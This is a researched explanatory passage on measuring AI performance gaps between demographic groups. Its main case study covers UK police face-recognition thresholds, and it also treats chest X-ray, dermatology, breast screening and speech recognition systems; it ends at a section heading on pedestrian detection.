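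How much these methods help depends on what other data the evaluator has. Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers per type. Their best method reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 points. Pulling the scores towards a common average hardly helped by itself, and most of the improvement came from using records of how earlier models had done on the same questions. Evaluators may have no comparable records for a small group of patients.

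Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, propose averaging the few lowest group scores, for example the worst three, instead of relying on the single lowest. They built image datasets with 400 groups each by combining 20 subjects with 20 visual styles. When there were many groups, using this average to choose a model's training settings led to better worst-group accuracy in the final test.

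Averaging the three lowest scores makes the result steadier, but it does not remove the bias. In the example with 20 equally well-served groups, those scores would still average between 83% and 84%. Averaging the scores of all the groups would remove the bias but could hide a severe failure in one group.

### Metrics that disagree

Even with unlimited data, a model's measured performance on a group depends on the metric. For example, three models might each flag patients for treatment in a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill.

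| | Model A | Model B | Flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged (of 100) | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Healthy patients flagged (of 900) | 180 | 18 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 31% | 74% | undefined |

The false negative rate is the share of ill patients a model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags as ill. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill. Model A misses the fewest ill patients, but Model B has higher accuracy and precision and a lower false positive rate. Model A is less accurate than a model that never flags anyone.

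If a model's risk scores are calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk are ill. Halving every score would leave the patients in the same order but make the model understate their risk. A model can be calibrated on average but overstate the risk for one group and understate it for another.

The same conflict affects worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, compared the metrics on several datasets, and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. This makes sense when a group is defined by both an attribute and a label. Accuracy among ill women, for example, is the share of ill women whom the model flags. A developer can raise it by flagging more people, but then more of the people flagged will be healthy.

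Marchenko and Somov saw the same effect in toxic comment classification. Worst-group accuracy defined this way mostly reflected the model's tendency to label comments toxic, so they defined groups by identity alone and gave toxic and harmless comments equal weight within each group.

The right metric depends on what people do with the model's answer. Roy and colleagues compare several hospital uses. A delay of hours in treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can be fatal, so they would compare how many cases the model misses in each group at a fixed rate of alarms. When a model predicts death in hospital, a false alarm can also do serious harm, for instance by prompting doctors to discuss the aims of treatment with the family too early.

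### When the best possible predictor performs unequally

Even the best possible predictor can make more errors in one group than in another. A gap in performance may therefore not come from a flaw in the model, even when the samples are large and the metric is suitable. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out which differences between groups produce such gaps.

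For example, a blood test might have two possible results, clear and borderline. In both groups, 5% of patients with a clear result have the disease, as do 40% of those with a borderline result. The most accurate rule based on this test, for either group, is to answer "no disease" every time, so the error rate is the share of patients who have the disease. In group A, 90% of results are clear, and the error rate is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 8.5\%$. In group B, half are clear, and the error rate is 22.5%.

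Pfohl and colleagues define covariate shift as a case where groups differ in their inputs but the same input carries the same risk in every group. They use causal diagrams to distinguish it from other differences between groups. Each kind of difference implies a comparison in which the best predictor should perform equally well across groups.

| Difference between groups | What differs | Comparison that should come out equal |
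|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | People with the same inputs |
| Label shift | How common the disease is | People with the same true label, if the model does not use group membership |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with the same input | People with the same predicted risk, if the model uses group membership |
| Presentation shift | How the disease appears in the inputs | People with the same predicted risk, if the model uses group membership |

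Under label shift, the gap between groups can depend on the metric. Suppose 10% of the first group and 30% of the second are ill, and a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. The true and false positive rates are equal, but precision is 47% in the first group and 77% in the second. If the model also uses group membership, it will rightly assign a higher risk to members of the second group. It will then flag a larger share of both the ill and the healthy patients in that group, so the true and false positive rates will differ too.

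To make these comparisons, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the test data. In the blood test example, an evaluator would give borderline results more weight until they made up half of the total, as they do in group B. The weighted error rate would be 22.5%, the same as group B's, so the different mix of results would explain the whole gap.

One application of the method used US census survey data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps between groups in predicting who earned over $50,000 than in predicting who had public health insurance. For insurance, adding a person's race or ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs were related to coverage differently in different groups.

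Even if a gap disappears after reweighting, the model may still be making avoidable errors. Suppose a worse model answers "disease" for every borderline result. It is wrong about 60% of patients with borderline results in both groups, so the reweighted comparison again shows no gap. But its error rate in group B is 32.5%, and the best rule would reduce that to 22.5%. Evaluators therefore also need to check whether a better model is possible, for example by training with more data from the group and seeing whether the group's error rate falls.

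All of these comparisons require test data that represent the people the system will serve. If doctors order the blood test for members of group B only when they are seriously ill, the data provide little information about the model's errors on milder cases in that group. Pfohl and colleagues show that neither ordinary nor reweighted group scores are reliable in such cases unless the evaluator knows or assumes how patients entered the data. Testing a random sample of patients from both groups would avoid the problem.

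## What happened when police face recognition was tested by group?

The algorithm that British police use to search custody photographs wrongly matched Black and Asian people far more often than White people. The size of the gap depended on a setting the police control. Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and changed the setting, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the change a month later because searches were producing fewer leads. A replacement algorithm will not be available to police forces until 2027.

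### Earlier tests

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made the subject widely known. They tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from six countries. Depending on the program, 21 to 35% of darker-skinned women received the wrong label, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Police mostly use face recognition to find out whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on that task in 2019, using about 18 million photographs. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. False match rates were generally high for African and East Asian faces and low for Eastern European ones, and higher for women than for men. Missed matches varied much less between groups. Several algorithms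 developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter.

Even in the best system available in March 2025, the false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This figure comes from research covered by the Federation of American Scientists and cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. The number of people affected also depends on the rates themselves and on how many faces are compared. If the rate for the men were one in a million, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800, which is negligible when a phone checks its owner's face but not when police compare one face with millions.

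### How a database search works

UK police forces share the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in police custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test described below, forces run around 25,000 face searches a month. An officer submits a picture, called the probe, of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell. An algorithm made by the company Cognitec scores how similar the probe is to the stored photographs and returns a list of the closest matches.

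The match threshold is the lowest score that gets a photograph onto the list. With no threshold, every search returns somebody, even if the person in the probe has never been arrested. Many searches return no photographs when the threshold is high.

Two error rates describe the result. The true positive rate covers searches for people who are in the database, and the false positive rate covers searches for people who are not:

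$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{searches that return the right person}}{\text{searches for people in the database}}$$

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{searches that return anyone at all}}{\text{searches for people not in the database}}$$

Raising the threshold lowers both. Fewer innocent people appear on the list, but so do fewer of the people the police are looking for.

### The test of October 2025

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 reference images, nearly all real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 images for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. The reference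 images included the volunteer's own photograph in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

When the volunteer's photograph was in the database, the algorithm ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. An evaluation that measured only this would have found almost no difference between groups. The differences appeared in searches for people who were not in the database, which should have returned no match. The table uses the laboratory's false positive rates to show how many of every 1,000 such searches would produce a false lead.

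| Person in the probe | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| White women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Asian men | 0 | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
| Asian women | 0 | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate also varied by age. It was 3.3% for people aged 12 to 20, 5.2% for those in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

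Most of the figure for Black subjects comes from women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Reporting results only by ethnicity would have hidden this difference, and reporting them only by sex would have shown 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

These figures are stronger evidence of a large gap than of any exact ratio. The rate was 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for White subjects, a ratio of about 140 to 1. But the standard error of the White figure is also 0.04%, as you would expect if a single volunteer had caused all the false matches in that group. One more such volunteer could have halved the ratio. The rate for Black women is more reliable, but it comes from only 60 women and has a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%.

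### How the threshold changes the gap

Lowering the threshold narrows or widens the gap, depending on how one measures it. As the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the false positive rate for Black subjects goes from roughly 140 times the White rate to 4.4 times, but the difference between the two rates grows from 5 percentage points to 39.

Ratios and differences often diverge in this way when one group's scores tend to be higher than another's. Suppose the highest false score in each search follows a bell curve, and group B's curve is centered one standard deviation above group A's. The threshold below is in standard deviations above group A's average.

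| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 3 | 34 points |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 | 14 points |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 17 | 2 points |

A strict threshold leaves only the far end of each group's curve, where a small shift multiplies the rate, so the ratio between the groups' rates gets worse. But fewer people in group B are wrongly listed, because that number depends on the group's own rate, which falls.

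At the 0.9 setting, the laboratory's test produced no false positives, but the algorithm missed more people in some groups than in others. It found 97.9% of Asian subjects who were in the database, 91.3% of White subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects, compared with about 99% of each group at 0.8. Neither setting meets the standard called equalised odds, which requires the rates of false positives and missed matches to be the same for every group.

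The results also suggest that the problem differs between groups. At a threshold of 0.85, the algorithm found 98.8% of Asian women with no false positives, about as well as it did for White women at 0.8 (98.6%, with 0.1% false positives). So it seems to distinguish Asian women's faces about as well but give them higher scores throughout, which a higher threshold for them would correct. Black women would need a threshold between 0.85 and 0.9 to reach the same false positive rate, but the share found falls from 98.0% to 90.1% over that range, so a separate threshold would probably lose some correct matches. To use separate thresholds, police would also have to classify every unknown face by ethnicity before searching, which would introduce errors and raise objections.

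### Who bears the harm

A false match can make a suspect of someone who resembles the person in the probe image and already has a photograph in the database, while the person in the probe remains unidentified. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so who gets listed depends on both the algorithm and whom the police are searching for.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated the combined effect by weighting its searches to match arrests in England and Wales from 2020 to 2022. The right-hand column below gives each group's share of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.7.

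| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

When the laboratory instead gave all six groups equal numbers of searches, Black women made up 37% of the false candidates and White men 4%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the probes can matter more than the bias in the algorithm. That mix is also skewed, because Black people were 4% of the population in the 2021 census but nearly 10% of the arrests in this calculation, so they are more likely to be in the database.

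Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, report that the database includes large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police must delete photographs they hold unlawfully, but a former biometrics commissioner estimated in 2023 that the database still held "probably several million" of these, according to Computer Weekly. Deleting them would eliminate the risk of a false match for the people pictured, whatever algorithm or threshold police use.

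### What the test cannot show

The laboratory tested face recognition on good photographs, in which faces were large and mostly in focus, and the photographers retook blurred pictures. The laboratory points out that frames from a security camera are often far worse, which changes the scores and may call for a different threshold.

The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test set, so each search has more chances to find a lookalike. False positive rates at a given threshold should therefore be higher in practice for everyone.

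The ratio between groups may well be smaller, though. If the 19 million photographs have the same demographic mix as the arrest figures, about 190,000 of them show Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million show White men, over 400 times as many. White men would then gain far more potential lookalikes than Black women would. The estimate in the table above assumes equal numbers of reference photographs from each group, so it probably overstates the share of false candidates who are Black women.

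The test also does not show why the gap exists, because the laboratory measured the algorithm's output and did not examine how Cognitec had trained it. A shortage of Black women in the training data is a plausible cause, given NIST's results for algorithms developed in China, but this is a guess. Skin tone alone is an unlikely explanation, since the rates for Black women and Black men differed by a factor of 25. Differences between cameras are also unlikely to be the cause, because the laboratory's volunteers were all photographed with the same few camera models.

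### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs had the findings more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe what followed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. After learning of the bias in September 2024, the council ordered a higher threshold. According to its documents, the change greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council withdrew the order the following month.

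That fall could mean two very different things. If $m$ is the share of searches for people who are in the database, then roughly

$$\text{share with a possible match} = m \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-m) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

At the higher threshold, 42 of every 100 searches stopped returning anyone. The reported figures do not show whether the lost results were mostly false leads or mostly correct matches. If most were false, the change spared many innocent people and saved officers work, but if most were correct, the police lost track of many suspects.

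The laboratory's results support the first reading, at least for clear photographs. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false positives from 2.7% to 0.2% and lowered the true positive rate by only 1.6 percentage points. Scottish figures also support it. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches in 2023–24, or 2%, although this includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images. If results elsewhere were similar, most of the possible matches that police received at the lower threshold did not lead to a positive match. But correct matches from poor images also score low, so a test with clear images is not enough to dismiss the forces' complaint.

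The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use, but the published figures narrow it down. The Home Office's summary gives a true positive rate of over 99% at the setting police use, and in the laboratory's results the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below. The group differences are large in this range, which is hard to reconcile with the summary's description of the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

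Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing".

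### Human checks

The Home Office mainly replies that people, not the algorithm, make the decisions. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that there is "human involvement in every step of the process". A trained operator compares the photographs, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. Officers must treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other evidence before acting. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of these rules.

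His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined those checks at the government's request and reported in November 2026. It found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without doing enough checks. According to CaraComp's account of the findings, police also did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, far above the 14% seen under the higher threshold. Forces had evidently not returned to that threshold.

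Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate had itself earlier urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and not to close any investigation without running one. Audits by the data protection regulator in 2026 found weaker compliance in searches of stored images than in live face recognition, which scans passers-by. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* lists training, record keeping and checks for bias among the areas that needed urgent attention.

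Even careful checks by operators would not necessarily close the gap between groups. If operators rejected nine out of ten false leads in every group, then at a threshold of 0.8, false leads per 1,000 searches would fall from 99 to about 10 for Black women and from 4 to 0.4 for Black men, so the ratio would stay the same. Checking is also hard because the algorithm has picked out the most similar faces from millions. The laboratory did not test how well operators do this.

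Nobody has a reliable count of the people harmed. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, but it is unknown how many people officers questioned after a false match. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a March letter from the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights to the home secretary, raised allegations that face recognition had led to the wrongful arrest of men from ethnic minorities. One was an Asian man who was arrested, after the laboratory's report had come out, for a burglary 100 miles away. The committee asked how many such arrests there had been, which may be impossible to establish where police have not recorded their searches.

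### The replacement and the planned law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory has also tested it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups, but gives no error rates by group.

A test with a few hundred volunteers can miss real differences between groups, so a finding of "no significant variation" does not rule them out. The laboratory tested both algorithms with similar data and methods, and the old one also showed no statistically significant variation in false positives at a threshold of 0.85, even though the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women. By November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office was describing the new algorithm as proven to be "without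 bias", a stronger claim than the published summary supports.

The same announcement set out plans for legislation that would require police technologies to be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. A new code of practice would set rules for all forces, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if it broke those rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) confirms that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. These are still plans, and searches continue under a patchwork of older laws.

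A duty to test would not have prevented the events of 2024, because the police already had the test results when they restored the lower threshold. To prevent a repeat, the law would also need to limit the settings police can use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would be restricted to the settings at which the new algorithm shows no significant bias. The Home Office says in its summary that evidence from the test will inform the recommended settings, but that police can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy".

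## How large are the gaps in medicine, speech recognition and driving?

The largest well-documented gaps are in skin disease. In a 2026 test on photographs of skin cancers, one leading chatbot scored three times as high on light skin as on dark skin. In 2020, commercial speech recognition systems made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Two large studies of breast screening found no clear gaps between groups of women, although many of the groups were small. In driving, the best-documented recent failures involve unusual scenes that any car may encounter, such as a stopped school bus.

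### Chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained standard image networks on three public collections of chest X-rays from US hospitals. They also trained one on all three combined, with 707,626 images of 129,819 patients. The networks learned to recognise a list of diseases and to answer "no finding" when an X-ray showed none of them. A group's underdiagnosis rate is the share of its ill patients who get that answer:

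$$U_g = \Pr[\text{model answers "no finding"} \mid \text{patient is ill and in group } g]$$

If a hospital uses the model to decide whom a doctor sees first, these patients go to the back of the queue.

Only MIMIC-CXR, the collection from a Boston hospital, recorded race and insurance. Its underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. A shortage of examples cannot fully explain these gaps, because 48% of the images were of women. In the collection from a government research hospital, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and people over 80. Some of its age groups were very small, and the hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

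The groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the model leaned towards calling these patients healthy, rather than simply making more errors of both kinds. This could be partly due to using one threshold for everyone when some groups are healthier than others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and 700 of 1,000 old ones. A model gives a "no finding" result to 30% of the ill young patients and 15% of the ill old ones, and to 90% of the healthy young and 70% of the healthy old. The underdiagnosis rate is then twice as high for the young. Yet a young patient with a "no finding" result has an 8% chance of being ill, compared with 33% for an old one.

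The study found such a reversal among people who received a "no finding" result, with women and younger people less likely to be ill than men and older people. The researchers still treat underdiagnosis as the main concern, because a low rate of illness among teenagers doesn't help a teenager whose illness is missed.

The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* cites later work by Ben Glocker and colleagues that measured such gaps. They set each model's threshold so that the overall false positive rate was 20%, then scored each group by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For "no finding", the score for women was 7 to 8% below the average across groups. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the score for Black patients was 11 to 12% below average.

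*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero, a newer kind of model, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. CheXzero was trained to match X-rays to the text of radiologists' reports, without any disease labels. Overall, it detected three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease varied more between demographic groups than theirs did.

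The same researchers tested CheXzero on 48 kinds of finding in a Spanish collection. The model's miss rate differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between adults under 40 and those over 80 for 45. The individual figures are less certain than they look. The largest gap between the sexes was 24 points, for multiple nodules, with a published interval of 22.5 to 26 points. But only 102 images showed multiple nodules, so chance alone could move that gap by about 15 points in either direction.

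General-purpose chatbots have a more basic problem with X-rays. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 1,500 X-rays for each of three conditions, with equal numbers of men and women. GPT-5.4 found only 4% of the cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97% of them but also reported the condition in 76% of the X-rays without it.

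Differences between men and women were small by comparison. The largest was for Gemini, which correctly cleared 49% of men and 41% of women who did not have an enlarged heart. The study made 27 comparisons between the sexes, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Equal results for men and women would also matter little if the model missed 96% of cases.

### Breast screening

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's own system on mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK. Of the women found to have cancer within 39 months, the system flagged 54% and the first human reader flagged 44%. The system also recalled slightly more women for further tests, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

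The researchers then compared the system with the first reader within groups defined by age, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation and breast density, and found no notable differences. The system's least favourable result was for women of mixed ethnicity, where the share of cancers it found was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. At the study's overall cancer rate of 1.7%, about 20 of the 1,132 women in that group would have had cancer, so a single case would change the result by about 5 points.

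*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* also found no notable differences between subgroups in a study of 45,602 women. But 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. Even with 300 cases and a detection rate of about half, the margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points. The two studies make a very large gap unlikely for the bigger groups, but they don't establish whether there is one for the smaller groups.

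In Kelly and colleagues' results, recall rates differed more clearly by equipment. The system recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older machine by the same manufacturer. In 2023, the researchers ran the system alongside normal screening at 12 London sites, using a threshold based on images from 2016. It initially recalled 11 to 12% of women, and they had to adjust the threshold. Any woman's images can become this kind of unfamiliar input if her clinic buys a new machine.

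### Skin disease on dark skin

Doctors often describe skin colour with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, each with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. They matched patients with types V and VI to patients with types I and II by diagnosis, age and sex as far as possible, so differences in disease should not explain a gap in AI performance between the two groups.

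They tested three programs that classify lesions as malignant or benign. The table shows the share of cancers each program found and its AUC, the probability that it scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers found, light skin | Cancers found, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
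| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | very few | very few |
| Dermatologists | – | – | 72% | 59% |

DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. The percentages come from only 49 cancers on light skin and 48 on dark skin, but chance is very unlikely to produce gaps as large as those for ModelDerm and DeepDerm. Three dermatologists who saw the same photographs also found fewer of the cancers on dark skin. Among common diseases alone, they detected 93% of cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin. This also matters for training, because many datasets take their labels from dermatologists who saw only a photograph.

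The gap closed when the researchers continued training two of the programs on images from the new collection. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Photographs of dark skin therefore contain enough information for a program to do as well on them as on photographs of light skin, and the original training data lacked suitable examples. The test images came from the same clinics as the extra training images, so the improvement may be smaller on images from other clinics.

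Changing the training method without adding such data did not help. Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) retrained DeepDerm with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-served group, in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, an earlier version of the study. The retrained model's AUC was 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin. The training data did not include skin type, so they used the source of each image as a rough substitute, which may have weakened the method.

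In early 2026, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues showed the same 656 photographs to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for the three most likely diagnoses (*Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). An answer earned 3 points if the correct diagnosis came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and none if it was missing. The average scores for malignant lesions were as follows.

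| | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Gemini was much more accurate than ChatGPT on light and medium skin but no better on dark skin, so Gemini had the wider gap between skin tones. Stating the patient's skin type in the prompt did not significantly improve either model's accuracy. Both models also suggested cancer too often. ChatGPT included a cancer among its three suggestions for 57% of benign lesions, and Gemini did so for 77%.

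The test gave the models a single photograph without the patient's history, and newer versions of both have since come out. But the test does show that the problem still occurred in general models trained on far more data than the earlier small, specialised programs.

Other recent figures vary widely with the test. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* puts the average AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. A 2026 study, summarised in Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026), started with a skin cancer model that had an AUC of 0.94 but true positive rates that differed by up to 50 points between patient subgroups.

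*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that the specialised model it introduces scored 7.1% on the worst-served skin types in the Stanford photographs, about five times a rival's 1.4%. The new model still failed about 13 times out of 14.

Good average results do not show how well a model works on dark skin. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three inexpensive models with dermatologists on photographs taken by patients. The best model's first choice matched the consensus of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, versus 28.6% for a third dermatologist's first choice. But only about 18 of the 78 patients reported having skin of type V or VI, too few for a useful comparison.

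### Rare diseases

Uncommon diseases in the Stanford photographs lowered accuracy about as much for dermatologists as for the programs. When Daneshjou and colleagues left those diseases out, AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 for ModelDerm, from 0.56 to 0.64 for DeepDerm, and from 0.72 to 0.82 for the dermatologists.

An ordinary classifier is also limited to choosing from the diseases in its training data. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in which the best program's accuracy, averaged over diseases, fell from 82.0% on a familiar set of images to 58.8% on a more varied one. Diseases absent from the training data were especially hard.

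A language model can name any disease it has read about, but it may fail to connect a patient's signs with that name, as open models often did in the test that Badhe and colleagues cite. Searching for evidence during diagnosis seems to help. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model consults medical databases and similar cases. Given a list of a patient's signs, the system ranked the right disease first 57% of the time on average, about 24 percentage points more often than the next best method, a language model that reasoned without those tools.

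Smaller tests give much less precise estimates. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Dermatological Diagnosis* (Tekchandani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) used 15 published reports of rare skin conditions. If a model got 12 of 15 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from 55% to 93%. The reports may also have been in the models' training data.

Tests that include only patients with rare diseases don't measure false alarms. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a model detects 90% of cases but wrongly suggests the disease for 1% of everyone else. Among a million people, it will correctly identify 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its warnings will be correct. A doctor who rarely suggests rare diseases may be responding sensibly to those odds, but patients who do have one then wait longer for a diagnosis.

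### Speech recognition

The usual measure here is the word error rate. It counts the words that a system replaces ($S$), leaves out ($D$) or inserts ($I$), and divides by the number of words the person actually said ($N$):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was about as large when both groups said identical phrases. This suggests that the gap came from how the systems processed pronunciation and the sound of the voice, since the vocabulary and grammar were the same.

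The difference grows when a task needs every word to be right. If errors were independent, a system would transcribe a five-word command correctly about 35% of the time at the lower error rate ($0.81^5$) and 12% of the time at the higher one ($0.65^5$). Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide.

In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied how speech recognition failures affect African American users. Participants had difficulty getting systems to recognise what they wanted, and the failures made them feel othered. Word error rate does not measure that feeling or the effort of changing one's speech to suit a machine.

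More recent results come from different speakers and recordings, so they cannot show how far the 2020 gap has closed. In the 2026 pruning study described earlier, error rates for English accents differed by a factor of 1.42 before any compression, compared with 1.84 between Black and white speakers in 2020.

Targeted data can greatly improve recognition of impaired speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* describes a competition that used over 400 hours of recordings from more than 500 people with speech disabilities. The winning team reached a word error rate of 8.1%, and 12 of the 22 teams did better than Whisper, a widely used general model from OpenAI. However, an average over 500 people can hide high error rates for those with the most severe impairments. Success with these adults also may not carry over to children, whose voices are higher and whose pronunciation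 is still changing.

Gaps also occur when a system identifies who is speaking, for example to let a customer into an account. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* reports average accuracies of 78% for white speakers, 70% for Latino speakers, 66% for Black speakers and 61% for Asian speakers. The researchers could test Microsoft's commercial system on only 24 speakers at a time, so the exact order of the groups is uncertain.

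### Detecting pedestrians

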